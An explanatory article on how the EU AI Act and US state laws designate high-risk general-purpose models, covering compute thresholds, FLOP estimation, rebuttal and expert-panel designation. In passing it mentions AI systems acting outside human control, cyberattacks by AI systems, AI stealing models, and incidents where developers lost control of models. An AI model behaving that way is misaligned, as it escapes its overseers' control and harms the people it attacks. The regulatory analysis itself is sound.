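# Compute thresholds and their rivals: how to decide which general-purpose AI is high-risk

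## What is being designated, and how training compute is counted

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawmakers in several jurisdictions have concluded that a few of these models need stricter rules than the rest, mainly because the most capable ones might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or might act outside human control. Such a law needs a test for which models it covers, and the test has to work on models released years after the law is written.

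Designation is the legal act or rule that places a model or product in a class with stricter duties, and an indicator is the fact used to decide whether to designate it. The best-known indicator is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and South Korea set theirs at 10^26. Whether such a threshold is a good test depends partly on what the law is meant to designate and on which operations are counted.

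### Powerful models and sensitive uses

In everyday talk, "high-risk AI" can mean a very powerful model or a sensitive application. EU law has a separate class for each, with different duties and dates.

The class for models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. Article 51 of the EU AI Act bases this class on high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", as when a flaw in one model appears in every product that other companies build on it. The definition does not mention how a particular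 customer uses the model.

The other class covers high-risk AI systems. An AI system is a product built around one or more models, with an interface, tools and a purpose. The European Commission's page *AI Act* describes the high-risk class as uses that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as CV-sorting software. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

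Systemic-risk rules apply to a model, while high-risk rules apply to the product that uses it. A recruitment firm that ranks applicants with a small statistical model, trained in an afternoon, can be running a high-risk system even though the model is far below the systemic-risk class. A recipe assistant built on one of the most capable language models is an ordinary product that uses a systemic-risk model. If the recruitment firm switches to that language model, both sets of rules apply.

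### What designation brings

The main requirements for developers of general-purpose models in the EU are technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out four more duties that Article 55 of the Act adds for systemic-risk models. Developers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models. They must also protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and misuse. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork, unless the model is in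 the systemic-risk class.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can now demand information, demand access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market, though the Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical dialogue. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's guidelines for model developers (European Commission, 2025).

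The AI Office used the first of these powers within the month. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), dates the first formal requests to 24 August and notes that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. In October, after cyberattacks by AI systems, the Commission pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' risks, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

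A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery or medical devices. Of the two classes, only systemic-risk models are subject to enforceable duties today.

### Counting by parameters

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form resembling scientific notation. The legal thresholds refer to the total number of these operations in a training run. FLOPS, also written FLOP/s, is the number of operations per second and measures a chip's speed.

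Nobody tallies the steps one at a time. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives two ways of estimating them, and developers may use either. One works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that the model processes during training.

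*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" takes about 2N operations. Training also needs a "backward pass", which works out how to adjust each parameter to make the next prediction slightly better. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is therefore about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the D tokens the model processes.

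Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example because Meta published the figures that most developers now keep secret. It dates from 2024, and it serves here only for the arithmetic. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Using the more exact figure of 15.6 trillion tokens raises the answer to 3.8 × 10^25, the number Meta's Llama Team reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Erben and colleagues also cite a finer calculation that includes the work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other, which gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. The short formula is good enough for a model of this kind, but it would be less accurate if developers trained mostly on very long texts.

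Because the formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, a model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. The worked examples in the Commission's annex include a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and another with 600 million. The smaller model used more compute, about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP compared with 7.5 × 10^22, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

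Many current models also require an adjustment to N. In a "mixture-of-experts" design, each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks, so N should count only the parameters used for each token, known as the active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion of them on each token, N is 50 billion. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention and still treats 6ND as the standard approximation.

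### Counting by hardware

The second method starts from the machines:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that maximum the chip achieves in practice. It falls well short of 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data to arrive or other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%.

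Meta (2024) reports that training the same Llama model took 30.84 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100, a chip with a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second in the number format that was standard at the time. Multiplying the hours by 3,600 gives 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At full speed, the chips would perform 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Assuming 40% utilisation, the middle of the usual range, the estimate is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

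That estimate is about 15% above Meta's own figure, probably mostly because of the guess about utilisation. Assuming 35% would make the two match. The low and high ends of the utilisation range give 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25. An outsider who knows only the chip-hours can therefore be fairly sure that this model used more than 10^25 and less than 10^26, but couldn't tell which side of a threshold a model fell on if it was close to it. The developer has logs of what the chips actually did, so it can estimate the compute much more accurately.

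Chips run roughly twice as fast when they handle numbers with half as many digits of precision, so an estimate of training compute must use the peak speed for the number format used in training. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who switches to a format with half the precision can therefore perform about twice as many FLOP in the same chip-hours and reach a threshold in about half the time.

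Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation. It works for any training technique and does not require a company to reveal its model's design or the size of its dataset. But it combines everything the chips did into one total, so if the law counts only some activities, the hardware figure cannot be used to separate them from the rest.

### What goes into the total

The EU's 10^25 threshold refers to "cumulative" compute, which the European Commission takes to mean, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That covers the main training run on a huge body of text, later fine-tuning, and generating synthetic data, which is training material that another model writes. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

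Developers may exclude from the total the compute they spend on testing a finished model, on failed experiments that produce only lessons for staff, and on generating synthetic data that anyone can download. They may also exclude the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, a technique in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then distils it into a small one with a further 5 × 10^24. The small model's official total need not include the large model's compute, so it falls below the EU threshold, although much of what the small model can do comes from a model well above it.

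Experts disagreed on where to draw these boundaries. Erben and colleagues would generally have counted only computation that directly changes the model's parameters. They would have excluded the computation used to generate synthetic data, partly because auditors can hardly tell such data from human writing. They acknowledged that the Act's preamble points the other way, since it explicitly mentions synthetic data.

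The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. This margin matters mainly near the 10^25 threshold, where a developer who reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

### How far apart the two thresholds are

The higher of the two legal thresholds, 10^26 FLOP, is ten times the lower, 10^25. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^26 in about six months. A model with 405 billion parameters crosses the lower threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the higher one after about 41 trillion.

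*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP and that of Google's PaLM (2022) as 2.5 × 10^24. The EU threshold is about 32 times GPT-3's compute and four times PaLM's, while the threshold in California and South Korea is more than 300 times GPT-3's. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the EU threshold, but less than two-fifths of the California and South Korea threshold.

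### Proxies and their errors

Training compute is fairly easy to measure, so it serves as a proxy for capability, which is hard to measure and is itself a proxy for risk. Either proxy can fail, and Erben and colleagues describe the link between capability and systemic risk as poorly understood.

A proxy can wrongly flag a harmless model. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may have no worrying capabilities by the time it is released. Its developer then pays for evaluations and reports that protect nobody, and officials spend time on it that they could have spent on another model.

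A training-compute threshold can also miss a dangerous model. It might miss the distilled model described above, or an agent (a system that plans and carries out a series of actions) whose ability comes mainly from long reasoning at the time of use. That reasoning uses inference compute, the computation a trained model performs when it answers or acts, which isn't counted as training compute.

Raising the threshold catches fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. The EU has a remedy for each error. If a model is above the threshold, its developer can argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission may agree and release the developer from the extra duties. If a model is below the threshold, the Commission can designate it by its own decision. The second remedy is harder to set in motion because somebody outside the company has to notice the missed model, whereas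 a developer caught by mistake knows it and has good reason to object.

Any other indicator would be a proxy too, with its own false alarms and its own misses. Five are in contention:

- Training compute designates a model once the arithmetic spent on training it passes a fixed number, as in the EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP.
- Judgement by a scientific panel and officials designates a model when experts have examined it and an authority decides that it belongs in the stricter class.
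- Broad legal principles set a general standard, with no number or list, and leave a regulator or court to apply it to each case.
- Classification by use looks to the task, so that the same model may face strict duties in hiring and none in a recipe assistant.
- Classification by autonomy, which Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes for advanced agents, depends on how long a sequence of actions a system may carry out without human approval.

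## The case for a training-compute threshold

The case for a compute threshold rests largely on the weaknesses of the alternatives. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) concede that training compute is "a very crude proxy for risk", but defend it because better measures are harder to take or become available too late. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, which makes the same case to EU regulators with more caveats, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

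Both list the same four advantages of training compute: it tracks capability, developers know it before release, outsiders can check it, and it rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

### Compute and capability

The link with capability matters most, since an indicator that had nothing to do with what a model can do would be useless however easy it was to measure. The evidence for the link comes from scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and comparing their loss. Loss is a score for how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, so lower is better. A common form of the law is:

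L ≈ L₀ + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, C is training compute, L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. Each tenfold increase in compute closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between L and L₀. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would close about 11% of the gap. Small differences in compute therefore matter little. For a similar reason, Heim and Koessler are not very concerned about the exact method of counting compute, because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

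Real models follow the pattern reasonably well. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, in which larger training runs clearly reach lower loss.

Getting from loss to risk takes two more steps. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model is more useful to someone who wants to do harm, and more people come to rely on it, so its failures do more damage. Heim and Koessler accept that both relationships are imperfect. On some tasks models got worse as they grew, and on others they seemed to improve in sudden jumps. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack, neither of which has anything to do with the model. Errors compound with each step. If each of the three links from compute to risk had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected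 the two, their overall correlation would be only about 0.5.

According to Erben and colleagues, training compute predicts a model's average performance across many tasks, though weakly, and does not reliably predict its performance on any single task. This is awkward for a regulator who worries about one particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen. A compute threshold can pick out models that are strong in general, but somebody then has to test them for the specific danger. The link between training compute and capability has also weakened as developers have found more ways to add capability outside the main training run.

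Training compute is somewhat hard to game as a measure of capability. A developer could stay below a legal limit on a benchmark score by tuning the model to do badly on that benchmark, with little other loss, but halving the training compute and changing nothing else produces a worse model. Better algorithms do allow the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler consider that ordinary technical progress, not evasion. The distinction would matter in a prosecution but matters less to a regulator, who faces an equally capable model either way. Erben and colleagues are more worried about evasion, and warn that every rule about which operations count encourages developers to choose designs that stay under the threshold on paper.

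### Timing, outside checks and cost

A large training run uses thousands of chips, so developers estimate its compute before they start. Erben and colleagues sketch a typical schedule in which a developer plans its infrastructure three to twelve months before training, settles the model's design one to three months before, and runs small trial versions in the last two to six weeks. The developer commits the chips shortly before training begins, and the main run lasts two to six months. They propose that the developer first notify the regulator when it commits the chips, because by then the estimate is reliable and most of the money is still unspent.

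With early notice based on training compute, officials would know about a model months before anyone could use it. They would have time to make sure, for instance, that the developer protects the model from theft during training. No rival measure is available so early, since testing for dangerous capabilities requires a trained model and counting users requires a released one. But an early notice can't include much about risk, because there is no trained model to test yet. So Erben and colleagues recommend a second, more detailed report after training and a third when the model is final.

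Outsiders could check a developer's training compute. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, so it could use the hardware method to confirm the developer's total without seeing the model's design or data. Heim and Koessler contrast this with capability, which an outsider may be able to assess only with access to sensitive details of the model. Whether regulators have the legal power to obtain the chip records is a separate question.

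Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting enough of NVIDIA's H100 chips to perform 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and preliminary experiments. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic. Even at that price, the totals look low; if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would be about $13 million and $126 million. By either estimate, a 10^26 run cost far more than most university labs and start-ups could afford, so a threshold at that level exempted them without officials having to decide who counted as small.

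A fixed threshold does not exempt smaller developers forever. By the figure Heim and Koessler use, the computation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, so smaller developers can increasingly afford training runs that reach the threshold. Heim and Koessler list this among the reasons a regulator might need to raise a threshold later.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler are most insistent that a crude indicator should trigger light duties that a developer can later drop, and that burdensome or permanent duties need a more precise indicator. Compute is crude, so a developer who crosses the threshold should have to tell the government about the model and examine it closely. The results then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would allow a few precautions from the start, such as strong security around the model, provided that the developer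 may relax them if tests find little to worry about.

Other fields of regulation already use simple thresholds to decide what needs closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency first compares the concentration of a contaminant with a screening level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if the concentration is higher. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create. Reaching that number of users triggers the assessment but doesn't imply that a platform is dangerous.

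Heim and Koessler would also keep compute thresholds out of most AI law. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, so they would deal with it through rules on use. Copyright and privacy problems can arise with a model of any size, so they would apply the rules on both to every general-purpose model. They see no place for compute thresholds in liability or criminal law.

A claim this modest is hard to refute with a single counterexample. Heim and Koessler expect the filter to raise some false alarms. Missing dangerous models is a worse problem, but they argue that models well below the frontier (the most advanced models of the day) are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. That may have been a fair judgement about the models of 2024, but it depends on what a given amount of compute can produce, so regulators have to reassess it whenever algorithms improve.

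### How many models to catch

By 2025 the proposal had become more specific. Erben and colleagues argue that a compute threshold works best when regulators use it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and works badly for tracking a fixed level of capability.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which of these aims the regulator chooses. If the regulator wants to catch every model at least as capable as the best models of 2024, the threshold has to fall, because developers need less compute each year to reach that level. If the regulator wants to catch only the leading 10 to 20 models, the threshold has to rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, even a regulator that reviewed the threshold every six months would have to allow for compute doubling between reviews.

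Erben and colleagues choose the leading models partly because the AI Office can properly examine only a limited number. They also think that earlier generations of models probably don't pose systemic risks. They therefore advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, but this advice remains in dispute.

Abilities that first appear in a few leading models get cheaper to reproduce, so a threshold that covers only the top 20 models will before long miss many others that have the same abilities. The study acknowledges this and would rely on other regulatory tools to deal with it, lowering the threshold only as a last resort. This makes sense if the purpose is early warning, since officials can see in the leading models what everyone else will have in a year or two. It would work poorly in a country that had no other regulatory tools.

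### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act comes close to the filter that Heim and Koessler describe. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities". This presumption stands unless the developer shows otherwise.

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines expect developers to estimate total compute before the main training run begins, so the notification deadline can pass before the model exists. A developer whose estimate is below 10^25 must keep tracking its compute during and after training. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and impose a fine.

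The developer may use the same notice to argue that its model is an exception. The guidelines suggest supporting the argument with details of the model's design and data and with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The argument must call the presumption "manifestly" into question. Promises of safeguards don't count, because in the Commission's view a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The stricter duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day it tells the developer, who must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

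The usefulness of this right depends on the phrase "most advanced models", which the Act uses to define high-impact capabilities. The European Commission reads it as a moving standard and says it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. If a developer's new model only just passes 10^25 while its rivals train with many times more compute, the developer therefore has a plausible argument.

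The Commission can also change the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that doesn't require reopening the whole statute. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change but doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down.

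Article 55 departs from the filter theory in one respect, because as soon as a model is in the class, its developer must mitigate systemic risks as well as look for them. Heim and Koessler thought the EU could fix this by using its codes of practice to make the required safeguards depend on the evaluation results.

### General-purpose and modified models

The Commission's guidelines add compute rules for two decisions that the Act leaves open. Unlike the 10^25 presumption, neither rule has the force of law. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, though the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

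The European Commission uses training compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, and so subject to the basic duties on documentation and copyright. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, such a model would reach that figure after about 17 trillion tokens.

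The 10^23 rule has exceptions for models it would misclassify. A model that does only one thing, such as transcribing speech, is outside the class even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it. An unusually versatile model can be inside the class even if it was trained with less than 10^23. The Commission changed the number after consulting the public and noticing that its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and research non-profits with no commercial purpose.

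The other decision is whether a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties. Under the guidelines, it does if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it isn't.

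The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, the law presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

The one-third rule is the weakest of the EU's uses of compute. Heim and Koessler, who defend training compute as an indicator, report that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of the main training run, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They also report that improvements made after the main run could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A company could therefore make a model much more capable while using far less than a third of the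 original training compute. The Commission says that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the compute used in the main training run. They proposed allowing for later improvements by testing the finished product, and possibly by setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. Lawmakers in the EU and California decided to count fine-tuning as well.

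### The American laws

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, brought the figure of 10^26 into American law. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so it would still apply if developers switched to whole-number arithmetic. Developers had to tell the federal government about such models, including planned ones. They also had to report how they protected the trained model from theft and share the results of adversarial testing.

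The order set a second threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler had doubts about it because researchers had published little on scaling laws in biology, and because specialised biological tools typically needed about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a great many developers could fall within the rules. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

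By then, California legislators had also proposed the threshold in a state bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047*, describes proposed amendments that would have let a state regulator update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts. Legislators then drafted a narrower bill, SB 53, to carry out the group's recommendations.

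The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and other material modifications. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations would have only the two reporting duties.

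Legislators widened that exemption as the bill progressed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature.

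The criteria for that review resemble Heim and Koessler's list of advantages. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The California Legislature acknowledged that this approach leaves a gap. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

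New York took a similar approach in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The original bill, as published by the New York State Senate, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

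According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's amended Act keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the $100 million cost test and the clause on distilled models. The original Act also defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute in total, including over $5 million on at least one frontier model. The amended Act uses California's $500 million revenue test instead.

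Dropping the cost test probably made the law cover more models over time. At the 2024 rental price and 40% utilisation, a 10^26 run cost about $126 million and would have met the test. If the price of computation halved again, the same run would cost about $63 million and no longer meet the test, although the model would be just as capable. Dropping the distillation clause narrowed coverage, because a small model that has learned from a frontier model is now covered only if its own training passes 10^26.

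| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25, as a presumption the developer can rebut | None |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million |
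| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Amended before taking effect | More than 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Compute cost above $100 million |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |

### Why the numbers differ

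Article 51 gives no reason for setting the threshold at 10^25 operations, so the usual explanation is inferred from which models the EU and American thresholds covered at the time. Heim and Koessler estimate that frontier models in mid-2024 were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The American order was meant to cover models above that range, which might have unprecedented abilities, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that large. The EU's threshold was at the bottom of the range and already covered a few models, including, by outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Erben and colleagues also think the EU's drafters probably chose 10^25 to cover the most advanced models of the day.

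The wording of the Act supports this reading. The Act ties the systemic-risk class to the most advanced models, so the class was bound to include some already on the market, and a presumption at 10^26 would have applied to none of them.

Heim and Koessler argue that stricter duties call for a higher threshold, other things being equal, but the two governments did the opposite. The American order set the higher threshold and asked mainly for reports, while the EU attached risk mitigation and large fines to a lower one. The EU partly makes up for this by letting developers rebut the classification. SB 53 has no such procedure because its threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer above it can't argue that its model is harmless.

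The tenfold gap between the thresholds is also smaller than it sounds, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half. If that growth continued after mid-2024, the largest runs were using between 10^26 and 10^27 operations by March 2026, when Governor Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act. The threshold that federal officials had set above every existing model in 2023 would then have been at the bottom of the frontier range, where the EU's had been in 2024.

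## The case for judgement by a scientific panel and officials

Because the largest training runs keep growing, people who know what current models can do have to keep revising any compute threshold. These experts could instead judge the models directly. They can consider how many people use a model, which training compute does not measure. They can also recommend the same duties for a distilled model below the threshold as for the large model it learned from if tests show, for example, that it is nearly as good at breaking into computer networks.

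Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this, since they want a threshold only to trigger closer examination. The dispute is over whether experts should examine only models above the threshold or also be able to select others, as EU law allows.

### How the Commission can designate a model itself

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class by its own decision if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out most of the procedure for an alert, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) summarises the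 rest:

1. Panel members start preparing an alert, which they may do at any time without a request from the AI Office. They need reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.
2. If they lack information, the member in charge of the task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand it from the developer. A third of the panel must agree, which means 20 of the current 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the demand is necessary and proportionate.
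3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, so at least 31 of 60. It must give a contact at the developer, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do, counted from the day the alert is complete. It can seek information from the developer, evaluate the model or request measures to reduce the risk, after informing the member states' representatives on the AI Board. It can also close the alert without acting.
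5. The Commission decides whether to designate the model, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

The 2024 text of Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model after an alert about a concrete risk. Oddly, it doesn't mention alerts that a model meets the conditions for the class, although those are the alerts most obviously relevant to designation. The omission probably makes little practical difference, since the Commission can always designate a model on its own initiative.

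A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only for objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the decision, the developer must wait six months before asking again. Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

All of this depends on somebody noticing the model. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. Any of these could alert the office to a model below the compute threshold.

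### The panel and its record so far

Panel members serve renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or elsewhere in the European Economic Area, with no more than three from any one of those countries. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and for expertise in at least one of eight fields, from cyberattacks to measuring training compute.

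Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. The European Commission says most members work in universities. Its list of members includes the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, lead author of a proposal for scoring models' capabilities.

The panel started late. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before its own enforcement powers began, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex. But it did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so for ten of those twelve months there was no panel to issue alerts.

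Since then the panel has mostly given advice. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, and afterwards contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, members were still working out the scope of their first projects, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

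That account mentions no qualified alert and no designation of a model below 10^25. *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), the Commission's report of the chair's briefing to member states a few days earlier, doesn't mention either one. The panel could have sent an alert in confidence, but a designated model should appear on the public list. The Commission therefore appears not to have used this route yet, so the case for it has to rest on its design.

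### What the Commission takes into account

Annex XIII gives the criteria for a designation decision. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* has seven entries:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a combination of substitutes such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training
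- the kinds of input and output the model handles, including special types such as biological sequences
- benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to
- reach in the EU market, which the Commission must presume to be high once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union
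- the number of registered end-users

Compute is one of several criteria on the list, which also includes autonomy and the scale of use, each of which some people would use alone. The list sets no weights or minimum score, and the Act's preamble calls for an "overall assessment". A model could therefore qualify with modest compute and outstanding test results, or perhaps with modest test results and a huge number of users.

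Read literally, the presumption about business users is easy to satisfy, because it depends on how many businesses can use a model, not how many do. A cloud company with 10,000 registered business customers in the EU could meet it on the day it adds a model to its catalogue. But the presumption establishes only the model's reach, and the Commission still has to decide whether the model belongs in the class.

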